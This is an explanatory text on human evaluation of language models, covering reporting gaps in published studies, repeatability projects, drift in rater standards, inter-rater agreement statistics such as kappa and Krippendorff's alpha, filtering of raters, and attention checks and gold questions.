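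Even a modest difference between groups of raters can reverse a result. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of a preference study in which fluent speakers of the language ranked the systems in the same order as in the original study, while native speakers ranked them in the opposite order. The repeat had only 11 raters, so it is weak evidence about native speakers, but it shows that results from so few people can't support much.

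Raters' experience with the task may also affect their verdicts. In the same month and on the same pairs of models, Arena voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to choose "both are bad" than those who had cast fewer. A study that uses each rater once may therefore get milder verdicts than one that keeps a regular panel.

Evaluators then decide which judgements to discard. If they decide after seeing the results, they can change the conclusion without meaning to. Suppose A wins 57 of 100 decisive judgements, which isn't statistically significant. One rater gave ten of those judgements, two for A and eight for B, and worked suspiciously fast. Without that rater, A wins 55 of 90, or 61.1%, which is above the 60.3% needed for significance with 90 judgements. The exclusion may be justified, but the evaluator should have set the speed limit before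 looking at the judgements.

In a large dataset, even excluding a large share of the votes may change little. The most active 1% of voters in Chen and colleagues' sample cast 22% of the votes, but dropping them only lowered the share of "both are bad" votes from 17.1% to 16.7%.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can allow for differences between protocols only if evaluators describe what they did. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked how often evaluators do so, starting with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used keyword searches and three language models to pick out 1,891 papers in which people judged long pieces of generated text. They sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that did not fit, and coded the remaining 284 by hand against 20 criteria. A paper got credit for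 a criterion if it gave any information on it at all.

| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Task instructions or guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% |
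| How the study resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Picture or code of the interface | 28% |
| Earlier work that supports the choice of qualities | 26% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
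| Any filtering of the data | 6% |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, and only five papers met more than 13. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expect that most studies can meet 15 or 16.

Among papers that reported these numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 items. Suppose each rater in a pairwise study of that size judges all 170 pairs. If judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the 510 judgements are worth about 54 independent ones. Such a study has a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the better model's win rate is at least 72%. It could confirm that a strong model beats a weak one, but would usually fail to separate two leading models.

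Most of the papers that described the raters mentioned their expertise or occupation. Half of them used people they called experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

Mei and colleagues also found that the share of papers on long-form text that included human evaluation fell from 66% at the ACL conference in 2023 to 44% in 2025. Half the hand-coded papers used model judges. Some researchers used human verdicts to check those judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how these studies described their human evaluations.

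The audit is limited to one group of conferences and leaves out translation and code. Only 22% of the hand-coded papers used pairwise comparison, and the coders looked at just the first human evaluation in each paper. Researchers may also have taken steps, such as training their raters, that they didn't report.

The coders did not always agree. On five test papers, the three assistants matched the lead authors' agreed answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.51. Elsewhere, Mei and colleagues give 73% and 0.54 for what seems to be the same test. With either set of figures, individual percentages in the table could be off by several points. The overall finding is safer, because even if the coders had missed a detail in the paper every time they disagreed, the typical paper would gain only four or five criteria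 and still fall short of 15.

A paper could also meet all 20 criteria without reporting the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the order of answers or whether the models' names were hidden, all of which matter in comparing language models.

### Attempts at a standard

Researchers had complained about the same gaps for years. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as fluency, and used 204 names for these qualities. Howcroft and colleagues compared the definitions and reduced the names to 71 distinct qualities. Some papers used different names for the same quality, and others used one name, such as "readability", for different qualities.

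The nine coders often had to guess which quality a paper had measured, because 279 of the 478 evaluations did not define the quality and 311 did not give the question that raters answered. The coders agreed poorly, even after two rounds of revised guidelines. The exact figure of 71 is therefore uncertain, but the poor agreement supports the main complaint, because experts in the field could not tell what their colleagues had measured.

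Howcroft and colleagues called for standard definitions and a standard form for describing evaluations. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provided such a form, known as HEDS. Each form covers one experiment, meaning one set of comparable systems under one design. Shimorina and Belz (2022) introduced a second version and acknowledged that filling it in takes substantial effort.

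Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, tried to make the Human Evaluation Datasheet easier to complete. This third version is an interactive web form with five parts, covering the study's documents, the systems, the sample and raters, the qualities judged, and ethics. It splits several broad questions into precise ones. For example, researchers no longer describe "the kind of evaluators" in a text box, but state separately whether the evaluators were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any were study authors. The form also asks how the researchers calculated statistical power, what the result was and where to find the code.

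Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form and registering it publicly before the study starts, which prevents evaluators from quietly changing the plan after seeing the votes. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) makes a similar proposal and selects 20 questions from the first datasheet. These questions cover the raters' training and what raters see on the screen, but not a language model's settings, so an evaluator who relies on them needs to add those.

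Elangovan and colleagues give advice on designing evaluations, whereas HEDS is a way to record them. Their framework has six parts: consistency, scoring criteria, differentiation, user experience, responsibility and scalability. Differentiation means using test prompts hard enough to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of capable models. User experience means drawing on research about how people use products, including the effects of appearance and bias.

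None of this has become common practice, to judge by the 2024 and 2025 papers that Mei and colleagues audited. They suggest one reason is that reviewers rarely verify the checklists that conferences ask authors to complete. Careful reporting also takes work, and it mainly benefits people other than the researchers who do it.

### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

Missing details became a practical problem when a group of laboratories set out to learn which kinds of human evaluation give the same result when repeated. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found 177 candidate papers and narrowed them to 116 by dropping those without a suitable evaluation, those that would cost more than $2,000 in rater payments, and those that required specialists such as doctors.

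Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for others to repeat the study. Belz and colleagues wrote to the authors, heard back about 39% of the papers, and got enough information to continue with 20. Often the person who ran the study had been a graduate student who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. Belz and colleagues ended up with complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%.

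Five of the six experiments they chose to repeat turned out to have flaws, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unsafe. Problems reported across the project included errors in scripts, mistakes in reporting and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running.

These findings made the original plan unworkable. The group instead began correcting and standardising each experiment and having two laboratories run the new version. It compares the two new results, so a flaw in the original no longer invalidates the test.

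The project's results from 2023 to 2025 cover 26 evaluations that laboratories repeated at least once. Belz and colleagues measure how far the original and repeat scores differ as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. A value of zero means identical scores, and they treat anything above about 30 as poor. The average was 16.35 for evaluations in which raters compared outputs and 23.06 for those in which they scored each output separately.

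Evaluations with more raters also tended to be more repeatable. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a value under 23. Simple answer options may also help, since seven of the eight most repeatable evaluations gave raters three options or fewer.

These patterns fit the case for pairwise judgement, but they come from a few dozen varied studies. The comparison studies also differed from the scoring studies in their tasks and numbers of raters, so the difference between 16.35 and 23.06 doesn't measure how much comparing outputs helped. Most of the systems were much weaker than current language models, and the gaps between them were often larger.

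One repeated evaluation shows why comparison might be more stable than scoring. Two groups of raters scored questions and answers about children's stories for readability on a scale from 1 to 5. The second group gave lower scores to the human-written examples (4.38, down from 4.95), the best system (3.85, down from 4.71) and the other system (3.14, down from 4.08), but the order stayed the same.

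### The case against a single protocol

Belz and colleagues conclude that the field should standardise the qualities that raters judge and the procedures for judging them. Once someone has shown that a standard procedure gives repeatable results, others could use it without testing it again. Results from different teams would also be easier to combine.

The right protocol depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for customer support needs long conversations, its own system prompt and raters who resemble its customers. A hospital checking summaries of patient records needs doctors, an explicit accuracy criterion and the option to answer "neither is safe to use". A public ranking needs broad prompts and thousands of raters. Mei and colleagues accept that different goals should lead to different designs, and ask only that researchers explain their choices.

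There is also a scientific reason to allow some variety: a result is more convincing when several reasonable protocols give the same winner than when one protocol gives it several times. If a model wins only when raters see a particular layout or set of prompts, its lead means little. In their later repeats, Belz and colleagues stopped trying to copy every detail of the original, partly because a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences.

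The evidence favours standardising how studies are described before standardising how they are designed. Evaluators could agree on what each criterion means and what every study must publish, and still choose their own prompts and raters. They could also include the same pair of older models in every study. If one team found that the first model beat the second 60% of the time and another team found 70%, readers would know that the two teams' other results are not directly comparable.

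### Comparing results over time

Even an evaluator who never changes the protocol can get different results a year later, because people's standards change. On the unchanged pairs of models that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024, it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

Across Arena as a whole, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The rate barely changed, even though the models on the site improved greatly, because voters' standards also rose and roughly offset the improvement.

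Each month's new voters were also stricter than the previous month's. On the same pair of models, they were 1.25 points more likely to choose "both are bad" in their first recorded vote. Replacing an experienced panel with new raters therefore wouldn't restore the old standard. Chen and colleagues also checked whether seeing an especially strong model made people harsher in their next vote, and found no such effect. The pattern would be consistent with people gradually expecting more as AI improves, but the data don't record what other AI systems they had used.

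Relative verdicts were steadier, though the evidence for this is strongest in 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models. From January to August 2024 it showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change over the whole period, while "both are bad" votes rose by 14 points. A shift large enough to hide or create a 10-point rating gap between leading models could still have gone unnoticed, because such a gap corresponds to only 1.4 points of win rate. The share is also an average, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

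An evaluator can correct the absolute verdicts by continuing to collect judgements on frozen reference models, which never change. Suppose raters reject both answers in 15% of a product's comparisons in January and 25% in June. If the rejection rate for pairs of frozen models rises by 8 points over the same months, only about 2 points of the product's 10-point increase come from changes in the product, its opponents or its prompts.

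Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the verdicts on its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting worse, and the average apparent decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so the method works better for a group of models than for proving that a particular model has changed.

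Frozen models still receive new prompts each month, so it would be a stricter check to save a set of prompts with their answers and show them to new raters, because only the raters would change. Chen and colleagues also advise keeping the uncorrected figures. If people now need more from AI, their dissatisfaction is real, and a company should know about it even if its product has not got worse.

### What to fix and publish

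Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, recommend registering the plan in advance, testing the code and running a pilot. For a pairwise comparison of language models, the plan should settle:

- **Purpose and size:** the decision the study will inform, the smallest margin that matters, the number of judgements and the rule for stopping.
- **Prompts:** their source, how the evaluator selected them and, where privacy allows, their full text.
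- **Models:** exact versions, dates of use, system prompts, reasoning effort, randomness, length limits and any tools such as web search.
- **Conversation:** the number of turns, and who writes the follow-up messages.
- **Presentation:** how the study hides names and assigns the order of answers, with a screenshot of what raters see.
- **Question:** the exact instructions and answer options, and how ties will count.
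- **Raters:** where they come from, their relevant expertise, training and pay, and how many judgements each will give.
- **Exclusions:** every reason for discarding a judgement or a rater.
- **References:** a pair of frozen models, if anyone will compare the results with a later study.

Afterwards, the evaluator should publish the number of votes for each answer option, the number of judgements discarded under each rule, and any departures from the plan. The most useful addition is a file with one row per judgement, giving the prompt, the two models, their order, the verdict, the time and an anonymous rater code. Readers who would treat ties or exclusions differently can use it to recalculate the win rate.

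## Measuring agreement between raters

A file with one row per judgement also lets readers check how often raters agreed, if more than one person judged some of the pairs. Two people rarely judge the same pair on Arena, but an evaluator who recruits raters can plan for it. If two raters judge the same 200 pairs, the measured agreement rate will be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

### From percent agreement to Krippendorff's alpha

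Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers from models A and B:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 35 | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| Rater 1: B | 7 | 25 | 3 | 35 |
| Rater 1: tie | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 48 | 37 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which both raters give the same verdict, here (35 + 25 + 5)/100, or 65%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Rater 1 chose A for 50% of pairs and rater 2 for 48%, so two people choosing at random at those rates would both pick A on 24% of pairs. Adding about 13% for B and about 2% for ties gives an expected chance agreement of 39.2%.

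Cohen's kappa compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the expected agreement, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.65 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.57.

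Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge every pair. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters. Every pair needs the same number of verdicts, m, but they can come from different people. If n_c raters give verdict c on a pair, the agreement on that pair is:

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (m(m − 1))

With three raters, P is 1 if they are unanimous, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if they all differ. The average of P over all pairs replaces p_o. To get p_e, the evaluator squares each verdict's overall share and adds up the squares.

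Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing verdicts, which are common when raters drop out or judge overlapping batches. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled at random. Pairs with only one verdict don't count. In the example, D_o is 0.35. The 200 verdicts are 98 for A, 72 for B and 30 ties, so D_e is 1 − (98×97 + 72×71 + 30×29)/(200×199), or 0.611, and α is 0.43. This is almost the same as kappa, which is usual when two raters with similar habits judge every pair.

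*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement statistics, points out that researchers disagree about such thresholds and that agreement depends on the task and the data.

A ranking can be reliable even when raters often disagree. In JudgmentBench, two lawyers would have agreed on only 56% of pairs if every comparison had been equally hard, yet the lawyers' pooled verdicts recovered the intended order well.

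### Ties

In the example, the raters disagreed on 35 pairs, but they picked opposite models on only 15 of them. On the other 20, one rater called a tie and the other picked a model.

One way to deal with this is to keep only the 75 pairs where both raters chose a winner. They agreed on 60 of those, or 80%. Chance agreement is 50.9%, so kappa rises to 0.59. This figure is a useful addition to the first one, but it is misleading alone because it leaves out the pairs that at least one rater found too close to call.

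A second way is to give half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In the example, agreement is then 75% and the agreement expected by chance is 52%, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.48. GDPval's 71% agreement between experts uses the same half credit, so it should be compared with the 75%, not the 65%.

A third measure counts only outright contradictions as disagreement. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, reports that human raters did not contradict each other in 90.0% of cases. The example would score 85%. But a rater who answered "tie" every time would score 100%, so this measure is of little use unless the study also reports how often raters called ties.

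### When one model nearly always wins

Now suppose that model A is much better than B, and that two raters, with no ties allowed, give these verdicts:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: B | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90% of pairs, but kappa is only 0.44. Each rater picks A 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, leaving only 18 percentage points for agreement above chance. If the models were evenly matched, with both raters picking A on 45% of pairs and both picking B on another 45%, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

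In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two people checking test materials for a benchmark agreed 97.75% of the time but had a kappa of −0.010. They accepted almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

The low kappa reflects disagreement about which comparisons B wins. In the table, when one rater picks A, the other agrees 94% of the time, but when one picks B, the other agrees only half the time. The raters' agreement that A is usually better is enough for someone deciding which model to buy, but not for someone studying A's failures, who needs to know where A loses.

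Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that changes less when verdicts are lopsided. With two options, its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of verdicts for A. For the table, the expected agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.88.

Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to one question, labelled "Complete", 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that when one annotator said yes, another agreed just under half the time. Neither coefficient makes this obvious, so it is clearer to publish the whole table of verdicts.

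Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the verdicts. Suppose the evaluator numbers the two answers in each pair arbitrarily and records which number each rater preferred, instead of which model. If A's answer is number 1 in half the pairs, each number gets about half the verdicts, so the expected agreement is 50% and the same judgements give a kappa of 0.80. This kappa shows whether raters agree more often than two people tossing coins would, whereas the kappa based on model labels shows whether they can tell when the weaker model wins.

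### What recent studies found

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) tested six model judges against human verdicts. Six unpaid colleagues judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. One rater agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers excluded that rater. Alpha for the remaining five was 0.47, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer.

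Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as the name of the preferred model or as a tie. With six models, that makes seven categories, and two random picks from seven categories rarely match. But a rater comparing two answers can only choose the first, the second or a tie. If 0.56 is the raw rate of agreement, labelling the same verdicts this way would give a kappa of about 0.32. The study's own weighted kappa, which uses these three options, averages 0.34 for the same raters. The alpha of 0.47 therefore makes their agreement look better than it would with the usual three labels.

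Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured human consistency as part of SAGE, a test for model judges. They recruited 20 graduate-level students to compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, which form 15 pairs. In the easier set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, one model wrote all six.

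Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, whose verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. These figures therefore measure disagreement between raters, with some position bias mixed in. They can't be compared directly with the rates for model judges, because each model judged both orders itself.

SAGE also counts how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 for the easier set and 6.5 for the harder one. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.2 and about 5.0 of the 6.5. Circular preferences therefore added fairly little.

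Research reports are harder still to compare. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (March 2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same three reports, drawn from a pool of six AI systems, and ranked them, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking each set took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings gave 600 pairs of reports with two verdicts each, and the two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs.

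In that figure, a tie against a decisive judgement counts as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but it could reach 77.5% at most, because half credit would add only 22.5 points even if every disagreement involved a tie.

The study also tested matching experts to topics. In one round, four experts chose questions close to their own field, and in another, all five wrote questions about subjects they knew very well. Only one expert judged each question in these rounds, so the study doesn't show whether matching makes experts agree more with each other. Experts agreed with the model judge on 65.0% of the 60 pairs near their field and 57.3% of the 75 pairs for questions they wrote themselves. With so few pairs, the drop could easily be due to chance.

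A larger study of research reports found more agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa ranged by topic from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

The study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained to predict such verdicts, but the real limit may be higher. If experts tend towards one verdict on each pair, and each expert gives it 83% of the time, two experts will agree on about 72% of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²). A model that always gave that verdict would agree with each expert 83% of the time.

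### What low agreement can mean

Raters may disagree because of faults in the study, such as careless rating or instructions that don't make clear what "better" means. They may also disagree because the two answers are about equally good, or because they want different things from an answer. Training raters to agree in these last two cases will make the results more consistent but less accurate, because the disagreement reflects real facts about the models and the people.

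Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement between raters in two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely reasons, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
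|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than raters' mistakes. The table supports the idea that preference matters, but the method can't measure carelessness. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even when one rater clicked at random.

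### Telling the causes apart

Four checks help identify why raters disagree: giving the same rater the same pair again, comparing agreement on easy and hard pairs, asking raters to explain their choices, and ranking the models separately for each rater. Each cause of disagreement should produce a different pattern of results across these checks.

| Cause | Same rater, same pair again | Pairs with a clear winner | Model rankings by rater |
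|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Verdict often changes | Raters still disagree | Close to random for careless raters |
| Unclear instructions | Verdict mostly stays | Raters may still disagree | Depend on how each rater read the question |
| Near-equal answers | Verdict often changes | Raters agree | Similar, apart from chance |
| Different tastes | Verdict mostly stays | Raters mostly agree | Differ in a stable way |

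Repeating some pairs shows how often raters agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without access to personal information about them. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though that gap could be due to chance in a sample this small.

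If raters gave their settled preference 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time, a rater who judged the same pair twice would give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two raters with identical preferences would also agree on only 68% of pairs. So if a study finds 68% agreement within raters and 60% between them, most of the disagreement between raters comes from individual inconsistency. Under the same assumptions, their settled preferences match on about 78% of pairs.

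Repeated comparisons should come after a delay and with the answers in the opposite order, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). If the order stays the same, a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. Reversing only half the repeats would also show how much of the inconsistency comes from position bias.

Agreement rates are more informative when studies report them separately for close and clearly unequal pairs. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the reports came from the best and worst of the six systems, and on 55.3% when they came from the top two. SAGE shows the same pattern between its easier and harder sets. Both results suggest that near-equal answers cause much of the disagreement. Published agreement rates are therefore hard to compare, since a study can raise its rate by including a weak model.

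The evaluator has to estimate the margin between the models from evidence other than rater agreement, such as the models' results on different prompts. If the evaluator calls a pair easy because its raters agreed, agreement on easy pairs will be high by definition.

Casu and colleagues recorded ties but not the reasons for them, so they can't tell what each rater counted as a tie. They couldn't expect volunteers to explain every pair. An evaluator could instead ask for reasons on a few dozen pairs where raters disagreed. If the reasons show that raters understood the question differently, the evaluator can rewrite the instructions and test them on new pairs. If agreement then rises, the original instructions caused some of the disagreement.

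Rating each quality separately can show why raters disagree. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports and rate them on several qualities. One expert's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. These two experts could disagree repeatedly without either being careless.

**Comparing rankings by rater.** In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own study of eight models that summarised sentences as emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers had scored every model from 1 to 5 on the same 290 sentences. Leaving out one rater at a time changed the overall winner in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first without one rater's scores and last without another's.

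In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, a conventional test on the averaged scores found significant differences within 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When they treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, they found none, partly because one rater gave clearly higher scores to summaries with more emojis and another didn't. They estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. The study used scores, but correlated judgements from a few raters limit pairwise studies in the same way.

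Ranking models separately for each rater takes a lot of data. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. These rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings. The researchers read this as evidence that most people's preferences differ greatly from the average.

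The differences between users' rankings may be mostly noise. Each user had about 59 prompts spread over 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. Even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings from so few votes. The large gap between 0.04 and 0.43 from the same votes also suggests that the fitting method matters a great deal here. Gârbacea and colleagues could check for noise by splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If the two rankings match each other no better than they match the overall ranking, there is no evidence of personal taste.

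### Removing raters who disagree

Some raters click at random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. Dropping the raters who agree least with the others is easy and always raises the agreement figure, even when those raters were reading carefully and had unusual taste. Their votes are hard to tell apart from those of someone who isn't reading.

Suppose 100 raters all judge carefully, and 70 prefer model A while 30 prefer B. A's win rate is 70%, a lead of 147 points on the score scale. An evaluator who drops the 10 raters with the lowest agreement will probably remove people who prefer B. If all 10 prefer B, A's win rate rises to 70/90, or 78%, and its lead grows to 218 points.

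In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of filtering raters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other was an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers. They ranked people by their average kappa with everyone else, and by two more elaborate methods, then removed those at the bottom.

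On the safety ratings, the kappa filter identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody, but only when it removed fewer than 10% of raters. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. As they removed more raters, all the filters eventually moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing less than 5% of raters worked best.

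The filters failed partly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can produce high agreement if that answer is popular. The 5% figure may not apply to pairwise judgements, because neither dataset contains them and their random answer order makes repetitive clicking easier to spot.

*NUTMEG* (2025) shows in simulations that standard methods of estimating each rater's reliability can misclassify raters from a minority with different views as unreliable. The paper's method allows groups to have different answers, but it needs enough raters from the minority on each item.

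The case for removing dissenting raters is stronger when the question has a right answer, such as which summary contains a factual error. When the question is which answer people prefer, the evaluator should keep them unless separate evidence, such as impossibly fast verdicts, suggests carelessness. In both cases, the evaluator can report the result with and without the removed raters. Casu and colleagues did this for the pairs on which both the model judge and the rater picked a side. The same model judge came first with five raters and with all six, though the ranking changed lower down.

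### Why agreement does not show that verdicts are right

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. If everyone picks the longer answer, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, even if the longer answers are full of errors. Instructing raters to prefer the answer with more citations would also raise agreement, even if nobody checked the citations.

In *NepPlural* (2026), three language models labelled Nepali comments about migration by the type of person speaking, and they had to choose a type for every comment. The models agreed with each other, but many comments didn't express any of the types. Against human labels, GPT scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a human annotator scored 0.75. On comments where both human annotators had chosen a type, GPT scored 0.85. The models were good at choosing between types, but they all assigned types to comments that expressed none, and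 measuring their agreement couldn't reveal this shared error.

Checking raters' accuracy requires a standard from outside the group. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, reports agreement and accuracy separately. All three of its human raters agreed on 81% of items, and their accuracy averaged 91% on 210 items that a more experienced team had also labelled. The accuracy figure is better evidence that the raters were right than agreement alone, although it still depends on the experienced team being right.

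## Gold questions, attention checks and rater screening

Some raters vote without reading, which increases the number of judgements a comparison needs. If a share ε of the judgements is random, split evenly between the two models, the preference margin shrinks from δ to (1 − ε)δ. The number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)². If 20% of judgements are random, the factor is 1.56, and detecting a margin of 0.06 takes about 1,142 judgements instead of 731. An evaluator who collects only 731 has about 74% power instead of 90%, and will typically see a win rate of 54.8% where careful raters would give 56%.

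Screening recovers only part of this loss. Even if the evaluator discarded every random judgement, they would have to collect 914 to be left with 731. If a tenth of all items are checks on the raters, the total rises by about 11%, to 1,015. If checks make up a share c of the items, even perfect screening saves money only when the share of random judgements exceeds c. With a tenth of items used as checks and only 5% of judgements random, it is cheaper to skip the checks and buy more judgements.

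That calculation covers only random clicking. Careless raters who follow a rule do more harm, because extra judgements don't cancel their errors. Suppose careful raters give model A a win rate of 56%, but a fifth of the raters always pick the longer answer, and A's answer is longer in only 20% of pairs. A's win rate is then 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 20%, or 48.8%, so model B appears to be ahead.

### Attention checks

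An attention check is an item that any rater who reads it will answer correctly. The simplest kind is an instruction to press a particular button. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of AI-generated dialogues about violence against women and girls, instructed annotators to tick a particular line of the conversation.

A check can also ask about the answers themselves. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 students and researchers compared ways of placing an advertisement in a model's answer. One check asked which version showed the advertisement earlier, and another compared the advertisement text the rater submitted with the actual text. The study collected new judgements to replace those that failed. These checks take longer to write, but they show that the rater looked at the answers and not only at an instruction.

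A rater can pay attention and still judge badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German TikTok comments about immigration. The researchers excluded one candidate who passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The gap was smaller in *Play Favorites*. After the researchers removed people who failed repeatedly, its raters were right on over 97% of attention checks, compared with the 91% accuracy on expert-labelled items mentioned earlier. Even the 91% is generous, because three experts rated each of those items and any rating between their lowest and highest counted as right.

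### Making gold questions for preferences

Gold questions are meant to test judgement as well as attention. They need a verdict known in advance, which many preference pairs don't have, so the evaluator has to find or build pairs that do.

An evaluator can make a gold question by pairing a good answer with a damaged copy of it, for example one with the ending cut off or the paragraphs shuffled. The original is almost certainly better, and raters' taste hardly matters because the two answers share a style. These pairs catch raters who don't read the answers, but usually miss those who skim.

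An evaluator can test whether raters notice mistakes in fluent writing by planting a single error, such as a changed date or a wrong step in a calculation. This test is fair only if raters are supposed to check facts and have time to do it. Someone who misses a wrong date may still be a good judge of which chatbot is more pleasant to use. In the earlier study of flawed experiment proposals, only an estimated 86% of the items were valid, so an evaluator should try new gold questions on a few careful people first.

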